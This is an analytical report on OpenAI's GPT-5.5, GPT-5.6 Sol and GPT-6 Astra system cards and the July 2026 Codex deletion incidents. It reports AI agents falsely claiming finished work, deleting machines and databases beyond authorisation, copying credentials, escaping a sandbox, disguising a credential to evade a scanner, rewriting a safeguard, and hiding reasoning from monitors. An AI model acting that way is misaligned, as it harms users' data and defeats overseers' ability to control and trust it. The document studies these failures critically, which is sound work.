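False reports looked much more common under test conditions. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, gave a near-final version of GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model lied about having completed it in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Impossible tasks are rare in ordinary work, and the monitor normally gives an exaggerated claim of success a low severity, so this result doesn't contradict the 0.01% figure. But it does show that a very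 low rate of severe cases is little help in deciding whether to believe the agent when it says it has finished.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: more persistent, less careful

OpenAI ran the simulation again for GPT-5.6 Sol, using sessions from GPT-5.5 and a pre-final version of Sol. In the July card, OpenAI reports that Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. It had seen increases of a similar size when its employees started using Sol, so the simulation got at least the direction right. OpenAI had already reported in the preview version of the card that GPT-5.6 has a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent.

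OpenAI says the absolute rates "remain low", but gives the numbers only in a chart. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article in Transformer, which covers AI, gives the value of the longest bar as 0.00251, or about 0.25% of coding tasks. The bar may stand for a single category, in which case the total for level 3 would be higher. OpenAI warns that the severity levels are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards, so this may not be a real 25-fold increase over the 0.01% in April. The reliable comparison is between the two models in the July card, which continued the same sessions under the same monitor.

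Even that comparison could be partly misleading, because the monitor relies on the model's reasoning. OpenAI found in a separate test that Sol describes planned deletions and reversions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 does, and cautions that this makes destructive behaviour easier to observe, not necessarily more common. Some of the increase in level 3 rates could likewise come from Sol's actions being easier to detect. False reports may instead be harder to detect in Sol. On impossible coding tasks, Sol's reasoning often contained a plan to be open with the user, while its final message presented unverified work as complete. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed these cases more often than with GPT-5.5.

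OpenAI attributes misalignment in coding to models being overeager to finish the task and assuming that an action is allowed unless the user has clearly prohibited it. It suspects that Sol got worse partly because it is more persistent than GPT-5.5 at the highest reasoning efforts, which let a model think longest and which OpenAI's employees use widely. Instructions that emphasise persistence can strengthen the effect.

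The card's chat results fit this explanation. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented how much work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. A chat message presents few obstacles, whereas a coding job can fail a dozen times before it succeeds, so the same model can be more honest in chat but less trustworthy in coding work.

### Three cases from inside OpenAI

OpenAI also published short summaries of three cases from internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor wrote them.

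In one case, a user allowed Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed running processes and forcibly removed worktrees (project files). Later it acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might have been lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

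In another case, Sol edited an internal research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it "knew it had not". When someone challenged this, Sol found that the script had simply set the result to the known answer.

The remaining case began when a remote job couldn't read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden stores of login credentials on the local machine, copied an access token file and two other files to the remote machine, and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running, but hadn't authorised it to look for credentials or move them between machines.

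The cases illustrate the three forms of misalignment that OpenAI describes, and in each of them Sol was trying to do the job. The deletion, which did serious harm, is the hardest to classify. It could have been a mistake, since Sol may have believed that the user had misremembered the numbers. But the user had named three machines, and Sol deleted things on three others when it could have settled the matter by asking.

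A confirmation would have helped with the machines, and probably with the credentials, if Sol had asked for one and described the action accurately. The research draft is different because agents add sentences to documents without asking, so the user would have had to check the calculation.

The summaries are the monitor's account of what happened, and a phrase like "knew it had not" is its interpretation of the model's reasoning. OpenAI doesn't publish that reasoning, so outsiders can't check whether a human reader would interpret it the same way.

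### What a low rate adds up to

The table shows what "low" can mean at scale, using a hypothetical in which Codex's 5 million weekly users each give it 20 turns a week (an invented number), or 100 million turns in total. The rates are OpenAI's 0.01% for GPT-5.5 and the 0.251% that Transformer gives for the July chart, treated as if both applied to every turn by every customer. Over 50 weeks, one user would have 1,000 turns, so the chance of at least one level 3 action is 1 − (1 − rate)^1000.

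| Rate per turn | Level 3 actions per week, all users | Chance that one user sees at least one in 50 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.251% | 251,000 | 92% |

The last column is calculated as if the actions were spread evenly, but they probably cluster among people who leave the agent running for hours on difficult jobs, so many users would see none and some would see several. Not every level 3 action causes damage. Still, even at the lower rate, there would be more level 3 actions every week than the monitor's moderate alerts in five months at OpenAI.

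OpenAI says the results in the table are most useful as a signal of risk in its own internal use, not as a direct measure of safety outside the company, because the two kinds of use differ. Its employees often choose the highest reasoning efforts, which it associates with more misbehaviour, so the rate among ordinary customers could be lower. But customers may be less experienced at giving the agent clear limits and may keep fewer backups. OpenAI publishes no corresponding figure for customers' Codex sessions in this part of the card.

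OpenAI advises users to supervise GPT-5.6's work as a coding agent, particularly over long sessions. This is sensible, but it fits poorly with the greater autonomy that OpenAI trained into GPT-5.6. Customers also have less information than OpenAI's monitor because, according to Williams and colleagues, the models' raw chain of thought isn't publicly accessible. OpenAI reports that monitors that can read it do substantially better than those that see only actions and final messages. A customer supervising Codex sees roughly what the weaker monitors see, and has less patience than an automated monitor.

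### One deletion, two headings

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 covers data destruction in two chapters. The "Model Safety" chapter has the destructive-actions test, under the heading "Avoiding Accidental Data-Destructive Actions". The "Alignment" chapter lists deleting data from cloud storage without approval as an example of level 3 misalignment, and describes the case of the virtual machines. OpenAI doesn't explain how it decides which chapter a deletion belongs in.

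If Codex overwrote a programmer's unsaved edits in the destructive-actions test, OpenAI would count it towards the "accidental" score, but if it did the same to an employee's edits, the monitor could rate it as misalignment. The test checks only the files, while the monitor also reads the model's reasoning. This difference in evidence doesn't justify the division into two chapters, because the method of measurement doesn't determine whether something was an accident.

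The card treats the same kind of overwriting as accidental in one chapter and misaligned in another. In a section on whether a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its reasoning, OpenAI reuses the destructive-actions test as one of several evaluations that "probe misalignment". The section also includes a test for needless requests for confirmation, which OpenAI treats as a way for an agent to avoid work, so an agent can count as misaligned either for deleting a file without asking or for asking when it didn't need to.

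The two sets of results can't be combined. The destructive-actions score is a share of deliberately difficult cases, while the level 3 rate is a share of turns in ordinary work and includes uploads, disabled monitoring and other behaviour besides deletions. OpenAI doesn't publish a rate for deletions alone. The "accidental" score fell only slightly while the misalignment rate rose, so how much worse Sol seems than GPT-5.5 depends on which heading a reader looks under.

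### Reactions and the risk of a quieter model

Outside readers mostly took the increase seriously. In *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, Mowshowitz writes that Sol is too willing to override the user's restrictions and has "a lying problem", which he finds frightening in the long term and already worrying for practical use. He also credits OpenAI's Micah Carroll, the corresponding author of the deployment simulation paper, with drawing attention to the problem and calling it concerning. NeuralTrust, which sells security for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in alarming people who run them, calls the finding the card's "buried headline". OpenAI does mention the finding on the first page, though at the end of a point about cybersecurity.

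OpenAI shared internal incidents with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which gave it more information than other outsiders had (METR, 2026). Some were more serious than the three published cases, including attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI says it has seen no level 4 behaviour from Sol, so it evidently didn't judge these attempts to be part of a broader misaligned plan. The public can't assess that judgment without more detail about the incidents.

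METR's main concern is about future models. If one showed far fewer of these behaviours, METR says it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment, because the model might have learned to evade detection. If OpenAI trains a model against behaviour that its monitor catches, the model may stop misbehaving, or it may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't catch. Either way, there would be fewer alerts. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't distinguish between the two outcomes, because telling them apart takes deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

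An early sign suggests that the reasoning could become less reliable as evidence. OpenAI tests whether its models can control their own chain of thought when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. It wants them to be bad at this, because a model that can't reshape its reasoning on request probably can't hide its plans there either. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 1.3% of cases with reasoning of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 0.7% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Sol still fails almost every time, and following an instruction about wording is much easier than hiding a plan unprompted. OpenAI says it is investigating the increase.

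## July 2026: Codex users report deleted files and databases

The deletions that OpenAI described in the GPT-5.6 card affected its own employees. Customers began reporting similar losses the day after the model's general release, and OpenAI explained them within a week.

OpenAI first announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, as a limited preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes stronger protections for "higher-risk activity, sensitive cyber requests, and repeated misuse". These deal with what users ask for, so they would not stop an agent from deleting its user's files. OpenAI's system card contained the warning relevant to Codex users, about actions nobody had asked for.

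The general release followed on 9 July, the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work and, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*, retired its Atlas browser. Amid these changes, customers could easily miss a sentence in a system card.

### Matt Shumer's Mac files

On 10 July the technology investor Matt Shumer posted on X that Sol had "just accidentally deleted almost ALL of my Mac's files". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), he was using Codex for a cleanup task in Ultra mode, which gives the agent a lot of autonomy. A sub-agent, which the main agent starts to do part of a job, misread `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder. It then ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, a command to delete his whole home folder, including documents, downloads and any projects stored there. Shumer stopped the command partway through.

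Shumer's post is a first-hand account, supported by a screenshot. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the screenshot shows the agent running an `rm -rf` command. The command is therefore reasonably well documented, but the extent of his losses is known only from his own account. Outsiders have not seen the full session log, which would show what he asked for and which approvals he gave.

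eWeek describes another case that closely resembles his. The developer Joey Kudish said that Sol finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had never requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent, which started deleting files from his home folder. Kudish recovered from backups but thought that Sol needed to be "toned down".

### Bruno Lemos's production database

On 13 July the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that Sol had deleted his production database, the live database that held his customers' data. He had asked for seed data, made-up records that developers use to try out a program on their own computers. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026), Sol ran the project's test suite, then started a cleanup that executed `TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE`. The project's separate setting for a test database address contained the address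 of the live database, hosted by Neon.

`TRUNCATE` empties a table, and `CASCADE` also empties every table that refers to it. In a typical application, the tables for orders, messages and payments all refer to the users table, so this one line can clear most of a database.

Lemos also posted a screenshot in which, according to eWeek, the agent said that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Integration tests check whether the parts of a program work together, and many of them empty the database before or after each run. The two accounts differ slightly. If the tests themselves contained the `TRUNCATE` command, Lemos would have lost the same data by running them himself. If Sol wrote the cleanup as a separate step, it added a command to empty a table without checking which database it was connected to.

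Nobody has published the session log that would settle this, and it is not known which permissions Lemos had given Codex or whether he restored the data.

Press coverage adds less confirmation than its volume suggests, because much of it starts from social media posts. The AI Incident Database lists the same four reports for both losses, a blog post and articles by TechCrunch, the Indian Express and The Register. TechCrunch describes users "posting horrifying accounts on social media", and the blog post and the Indian Express article also start from social media posts. According to eWeek, Gizmodo covered Shumer and Lemos too. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, says the deletions "affected users globally". But AI wrote that summary from press coverage, and it is dated 12 July, a day before the date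 given for Lemos's loss.

Ammon News' *OpenAI gives warning about potentially disastrous ChatGPT behaviour* (2026) opens by stating that ChatGPT can delete people's files "without telling them", which doesn't fit these cases. Sol did not ask Lemos first, but it told him afterwards, and its message is the best evidence he has.

### OpenAI's explanation

Thibault Sottiaux, known as Tibo, leads engineering for Codex. He answered on X, and Willison (2026) quoted the central part of his statement on 16 July. OpenAI had "investigated a handful of reports where GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files", and found that this most commonly happened when:

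- the user had enabled full-access mode and ran Codex without the sandbox and without auto-review;
- the model tried to override the HOME variable to define a temporary directory;
- the model made "an honest mistake" and deleted the real home folder instead.

Sottiaux said that auto-review, an automatic check on the agent's commands, looks for high-risk actions of this kind and rejects them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), which reproduces an InfoWorld report, quotes him as saying that this was "of course not how we want the system to behave", even for a user in full-access mode without the safeguards. He said such incidents happened "extremely rarely" and promised a detailed post-mortem (an analysis of the cause) in the following days.

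Some reports changed his meaning. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* turned "most commonly" into "almost always", which leaves less room for other causes. It also said that the model accidentally clears the HOME variable, but the model deleted the folder whose address the variable contains. Clearing the variable itself would do little harm.

Sottiaux gave no rate, so "extremely rarely" is impossible to check. He counted only the reports that OpenAI investigated. A handful among 5 million weekly users is one in several hundred thousand, but there could have been many more deletions. For example, if OpenAI looked into ten cases and only one affected user in a hundred complained (both numbers are invented), there would have been 1,000 deletions, or one for every 5,000 users. The rate would be higher still among people who had turned off the sandbox, and they are the ones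 who need to know it. A Slashdot reader similarly argued that most affected people wouldn't post about it and that some couldn't because of confidentiality agreements with their employers.

### How the cleanup deletes the wrong folder

An environment variable is a named value that the operating system gives to each program it starts. HOME holds the location of the user's home folder, for example `/Users/anna`. Many programs save their settings there, so developers often point HOME at an empty temporary folder before running tests, so that the tests can't touch their real settings. The step that led to the deletions was therefore probably a precaution.

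Sottiaux described the error in words, without the commands. The following is a reconstruction with invented folder names:

1. `mktemp -d` creates an empty temporary folder and prints its address, say `/tmp/test-71`.
2. `export HOME=/tmp/test-71` makes HOME point to that folder.
3. `npm test` runs the project's tests, which write their settings into `/tmp/test-71`.
4. `rm -rf "$HOME"` deletes whatever folder HOME points to.

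A shell is the program that reads commands and runs them. If one shell runs all four lines, the last line removes only `/tmp/test-71`. But a change to a variable lasts only as long as the shell in which it was made. If the agent opens a new shell for the fourth command, HOME is `/Users/anna` again, and the same line deletes Anna's entire home directory.

The error can also fit on one line, and human programmers make it in this form too. The shell fills in `$HOME` before it applies the new value, so `HOME=/tmp/test-71 rm -rf "$HOME"` deletes `/Users/anna`, although it looks as if it deletes the temporary folder.

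Sub-agents make the problem more likely. The main agent may redefine HOME and then tell a sub-agent to remove `$HOME`, but a sub-agent with its own shell gets the original value. This fits the account of Shumer's loss, in which a sub-agent replaced the variable with the wrong path. It may also fit Kudish's, though a path could be wrong or incomplete for other reasons.

The `-f` in the command makes `rm` delete files without a confirmation prompt. `rm` deletes files one at a time, so Shumer could save some by stopping it. The default sandbox would have confined the damage to the current project.

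This mechanism is the best support for the phrase "honest mistake". Each command makes sense for an agent trying to tidy up after itself, and the last would have been correct if the redefinition had still applied. An agent that wanted to wipe the folder would have had no reason to create a temporary one first. Still, the reconstruction shows only that an innocent explanation is plausible. Outsiders can't read the model's reasoning in the reported sessions, though OpenAI can if it has them.

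### Why this doesn't explain the database

Lemos lost data when Sol emptied a database on a remote server, because a setting labelled as the test database contained the address of the live one. No home folder, temporary folder or redefined variable was involved, so Sottiaux's explanation doesn't cover this loss. He claimed only to explain deleted files. Reports caused confusion by placing his statement directly after both losses, which made them seem to have the same cause.

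In each case, the agent deleted something it had wrongly identified as disposable, relying on a name without checking what the name referred to. `$HOME` was supposed to refer to a temporary folder, and the test database's address was supposed to lead to a test database. A model can make the first error on any computer, but it can make the second only where someone has stored the wrong address.

Permissions also played a different part because Neon's database is on a remote server. OpenAI requires approval for network access by default, so Lemos had either loosened the defaults or approved a command. Approving one would have been easy, since a request to run the project's tests looks routine and the word `TRUNCATE` may have appeared only in a file that the tests load. Auto-review could miss it for the same reason.

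### What OpenAI changed

In the July statement, Sottiaux said OpenAI would update the developer message (its standing instructions to the model), guide more users towards safer permission modes, and add safeguards to the harness, the software that runs the model's commands. The trade site it-daily understood the last measure as a technical block on deletions in users' system directories, which is more than Sottiaux promised.

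*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the first harness change, version 0.144.5 of the Codex command-line tool, released on 16 July, six days after Shumer's post. Codex already had a detector for dangerous commands that recognised `rm -rf`. The new version also recognises other spellings of that command, such as `rm -f -r` or `rm --recursive --force`, and commands that build a deletion indirectly. But the command in Shumer's case was a plain `rm -rf`, so the older detector must have been inactive in his session or failed to block it. Recognising more spellings wouldn't help with either problem.

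Accounts of the later fixes are second-hand. *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an August summary by the aggregator Daily News, attributes three steps to OpenAI: instructions not to reuse system environment variables, stronger automatic checks on high-risk deletions, and further reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour. *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), from the consultancy newsletter Renascence, relays The Decoder's report that deletion commands now verify their target before they run and that OpenAI closed a route by which Codex could enter full-access mode unintentionally.

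The instruction about variables addresses the cause of the home-folder deletions. If the agent calls its temporary folder WORKDIR instead of HOME, the variable has no value in a new shell, so `rm -rf "$WORKDIR"` deletes nothing. The protection isn't complete, because `rm -rf "$WORKDIR"/*` would then become `rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete everything on the disk. The detector should catch that kind of command.

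Checking the target is useful only if the check runs on the deletion that actually happens. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a loss with Claude, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked for a script to clear up the temporary files that agents leave behind. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete the home folder, and it did. The test's cleanup step then used the same variable name and deleted the home folder. The similarity to OpenAI's case suggests that agents from different companies are prone to this error, and that Sol's training isn't the only cause.

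None of the file checks would have helped Lemos, because he lost his data through a database connection, which a detector that looks for `rm` would not flag. Safer permission modes might have prevented the loss by blocking the connection, and the additional training might carry over to databases, but neither account of the August fixes mentions databases.

Neither account gives a rate of deletions before and after the changes. Complaints about destructive actions have continued with later models. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, posted on the public page for reporting Codex faults, a user called lasertiger blames GPT-6 Sol, running in Codex version 0.166.0, for a loss of more than $10,000. Systemd is the Linux component that starts and manages a server's other programs. This unverified account describes a different failure, so it doesn't show whether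 OpenAI fixed the home-folder error, but it suggests that the wider problem continued after that fix.

### Was it the model or the settings?

Critics could point to OpenAI's earlier disclosures in the system card, including Sol's higher rate of severity 3 actions and the employee's wrongly deleted machines. OpenAI had also dropped the extra cautionary instructions. A blog post listed by the AI Incident Database is titled *The Warning Was in the Manual*. On this view, OpenAI knew that the model was more likely to destroy data, sold it to millions of people as a more autonomous agent, and then called the result an honest mistake. Ammon News quotes Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, as saying that by "racing these techniques ahead, we are asking for trouble".

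Other people blamed the users. On Slashdot, a commenter called Bahbus argued that Codex turns full access off and auto-review on by default, so Shumer must have changed both settings. Bahbus's own agents work on a fresh copy of the project and can't write to the original, so recovering from a deletion only takes a restart. Another commenter asked who would give a language model access to a production system. The case for blaming the user is strongest for Lemos, since anyone who ran his tests with that address might have emptied the database. Keeping a backup is also good advice, because it protects against causes of data loss that OpenAI hasn't found yet.

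The argument does less to explain why people turn the safeguards off. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported losing about 240 GB while Codex was running with full access. They had enabled it because the sandboxed version couldn't create files without running Python scripts. Another participant said they had asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to delete unnecessary files in a project folder, and it went on to delete 700 GB from their main drive. Neither account is verified, but if the second is accurate, such losses did not start with GPT-5.6. If the safe setting gets in the way of ordinary work, many users will choose the unsafe one, and a company can foresee that. If full-access mode could also start unintentionally, as reported, the case against some users would be weaker still.

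Another Slashdot commenter pointed out that every ordinary program has had access to the user's whole home folder for decades, and that people who lost files to a word processor would blame the word processor.

Sottiaux said the behaviour was wrong even in full-access mode, so he did not side with people who criticised the users. He disagrees with OpenAI's critics less than it seems, because severity 3 doesn't require bad intent. Accidentally deleting someone's home folder can be both an honest mistake and severity 3 misalignment.

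The card covered these losses only in general terms. OpenAI had told customers that Sol was more likely to do damage, but even a close reader of the card would not have learned to keep Sol away from `$HOME`. OpenAI had attributed Sol's behaviour to overeagerness, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* connects the card's account of destructive workarounds to the July reports. Overeagerness fits Kudish's case, since his agent began a cleanup he hadn't asked for. It fits Shumer's case less well, because an agent can follow its instructions exactly and still get a variable's value wrong. Lemos's loss also depended on a wrong address in his project.

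## GPT-6 Astra: staying within authorisation as a release test

While Codex users were reporting deleted files in July 2026, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July), a post about an unreleased general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. A limited group of employees had used the model under monitoring. It did things that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and safeguards.

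### A result meant only for Slack

In one internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat app, but it followed the contest's rules, which ask entrants to submit publicly on GitHub. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

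Spending an hour getting out of a sandbox is harder to explain as a slip than choosing the wrong one of two conflicting instructions. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

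OpenAI mostly calls these "unwanted actions", but uses "misaligned actions" when it describes replaying the sessions with new safeguards. It never calls them mistakes, although four days earlier its head of Codex engineering had called the deletion of users' home folders "an honest mistake". The evidence supports the different wording, at least for the scanner, because the model had stated its purpose.

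OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time isn't enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence produces a result nobody would approve. Confirmations have the same weakness. The new monitor follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and trained the model to remember them better.

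In the replayed sessions, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, though OpenAI gives no numbers. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low-severity. One was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end in its computing environment, but it timed out before it ran. A user with other work running there might have considered it more severe.

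After OpenAI agents also broke into the AI company Hugging Face that July, OpenAI tightened its procedures again, requiring new models to pass alignment tests before employees could use them as coding agents. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI said it had trained the model to respect safety restrictions and added monitoring that could stop potentially unauthorised activity. In the card of 3 September, OpenAI cites Astra's respect for restrictions as a reason for releasing it even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. It says the alignment results "make us confident in still deploying this model".

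### Workplace tasks with traps

In its safety overview, OpenAI says Astra is "significantly less likely to perform misaligned and potentially destructive actions" than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's examples are unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and bypassed controls. The main evidence is a test in realistic workplace applications, including email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. OpenAI made the tasks adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely.

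OpenAI ran the test with its confirmation policy, which users get by default, and without it. The table gives the share of cases with a bad outcome.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
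| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Data exfiltration means sending data somewhere it shouldn't go. The rates can't all be shares of the same tasks, because Sol's 38.0% for transactions is higher than its overall 18.8%. OpenAI probably counted each kind of outcome only on tasks where it could occur.

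The claim holds up overall, but the size of the improvement depends on whether the models had the policy. Sol went wrong 5.5 times as often as Astra without it and 2.7 times as often with it, which is how customers use the models. By the approximation used earlier for the destructive-actions scores, the overall gap with the policy would be statistically significant with about 160 cases per model, while the gap in transactions (7.4% against 4.3%) would need about 440. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, though Sol's 0.2% for circumventing restrictions implies more than 400 runs of that test.

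Under the default policy, the models hardly differ on two of OpenAI's four examples. Neither model took a destructive action, and the rate of circumventing restrictions fell only from 0.2% to zero. "Excessive access" has no row of its own. The large gains for customers were in messages sent without permission and in data exfiltration, though Astra still exposed data in about one case in 22. The tasks are deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

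Astra without the policy did about as well on transactions as Sol with it. That matters for developers who write no rules of their own, because they rely on whatever caution the model learned in training. It also means the policy helps Astra less, removing only about an eighth of its bad outcomes compared with more than half of Sol's.

Every row counts as misaligned, whatever the cause. If two customers have nearly the same name and the agent sends one of them the other's invoice, the test would presumably record it as unauthorised communication or exfiltration, whether the agent misread the name or ignored the difference.

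### What replaced the older tests

In the card's safety and alignment chapters, OpenAI doesn't publish Astra's confirmation recall or its score on the destructive-actions test, both of which it reported for GPT-5.6 in July. Tests called "Destructive Actions" and "Confirmation Consent" appear only in the chapter on monitoring, where OpenAI uses them to check whether a second model can tell from Astra's reasoning what Astra did, not to measure how often Astra did it.

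The workplace test partly replaces confirmation recall, because it counts a purchase made without asking as an unauthorised transaction. But it might not count such a purchase if the agent happened to buy the right thing, depending on how OpenAI graded the cases.

The row for destructive actions is a poor substitute for the older test. Sol scored 0.0% in that row under the default policy, but in July it had overwritten someone else's work in 17% of cases on the older destructive-actions test. The two tests evidently create different situations, since a project management tool with two similar folders is not much like a code file that a programmer is halfway through editing. The published scores therefore don't show whether Astra is more careful than Sol with a Codex user's unsaved work.

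OpenAI did add three tests of how the agent reacts to a limit. It ran them without the safeguards that surround the released product.

- **Auto-review.** Each session began just after Codex's automatic check had refused a command. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar. Astra never did.
- **Warnings.** The obstacle came from the environment, such as a message denying access. Sol looked for another way in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.
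- **A planted shortcut.** The model had a very hard hacking exercise, and an easier target nearby that wasn't part of the assignment. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the easier target in 55.4% of runs. Astra made none.

OpenAI built the tests of auto-review and warnings after Astra's training had finished, so Astra can't have learned their answers. These tests are therefore better evidence than the old destructive-actions test, which measured the behaviour OpenAI had just trained. Astra still went against the spirit of a warning in 19% of runs, although the stakes were mostly low.

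The rates reported for Sol also varied. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's launch announcement that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time", apparently in the same hacking test. When OpenAI ran a slightly updated version of the test later in September, Sol attempted the shortcut in 59.6% of cases, while Astra's rate stayed at zero. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the card that no failures in these tests "does not establish" that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

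### Half as many flags from a model that writes down less

OpenAI also repeated its deployment simulation on internal Codex sessions. On 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations at severity 3 or above, and 73 of Sol's. That is 0.063% against 0.135%, or 53% fewer. A standard approximation for the ratio of two small counts gives a 95% interval of

exp(ln(34/73) ± 1.96 × √(1/34 + 1/73)) ≈ 0.31 to 0.70

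so the reduction is somewhere between 30% and 69%, and chance is a poor explanation for it. Less serious flags fell too, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. Flags for searching out credentials became more frequent.

OpenAI describes four of Astra's severity 3 cases. In one, a user wanted an hourly helper to watch for failing code checks and fix them. Astra gave the helper every available permission across the user's chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it to run. In another, a user asked for an emergency change to go live directly from unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed only the main, reviewed version to go live, so Astra rewrote the safeguard to make an exception, which the user had not asked it to do.

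OpenAI identified these cases by "judging the model's chain of thought". The GPT-5.6 card relied on the same kind of evidence, but Astra's reasoning contains less of it. Astra's chains of thought are shorter than Sol's, sometimes empty, and more often omit or soften the incriminating part. Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in them. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

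OpenAI also ordered Astra to attack a planted target and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning, without asking it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less than when it hadn't been told, and the monitor caught fewer of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of them.

Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports that Astra is "more likely to intentionally conceal" its reasoning. This claim is stronger than most of the evidence supports, because most of it comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide something, though the result with the monitor partly supports the claim. Bensinger also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment".

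Could the fall in flags come entirely from the monitor seeing less? If it catches a share r of each model's real cases, the two models would have equal true rates when

34 / r(Astra) = 73 / r(Sol), or r(Astra) ≈ 0.47 × r(Sol)

If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol, and the monitor caught 95% of Sol's serious cases, it must have caught only 44% of Astra's. Such a large drop in detection seems unlikely for deleted data, because OpenAI found that highly destructive actions can usually be recognised without the model's reasoning, and its production monitor checks actions as well as reasoning. It is more plausible for overly broad permissions, which look like routine work unless the model explains what it is doing. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in its own hacking tests that models often didn't reason about cheating in their chain of thought. Astra probably did misbehave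 less than Sol in these sessions, but by an uncertain margin, and the 53% figure is more likely to overstate the improvement than understate it.

The workplace results are more reliable on this point because they count outcomes, such as a completed purchase, that presumably don't depend on what the model wrote beforehand.

A model could behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed the sessions in which either model mentioned this, it found an even larger reduction, 57%. But this removes only the sessions in which a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra writes down less. Apollo Research found that a near-final version of Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one task, compared with 36% for Sol. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra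 mentioned being evaluated in half of its samples in Apollo's tests. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

### Attacks outside the exercise

UK AISI also tested whether the models would launch attacks nobody had requested, and Astra did worse than Sol. The institute gave them difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed, then watched whether they attacked outside software projects that other programs depend on (supply-chain attacks). Other language models simulated every response to the tested models' actions, so the tested models touched no real system.

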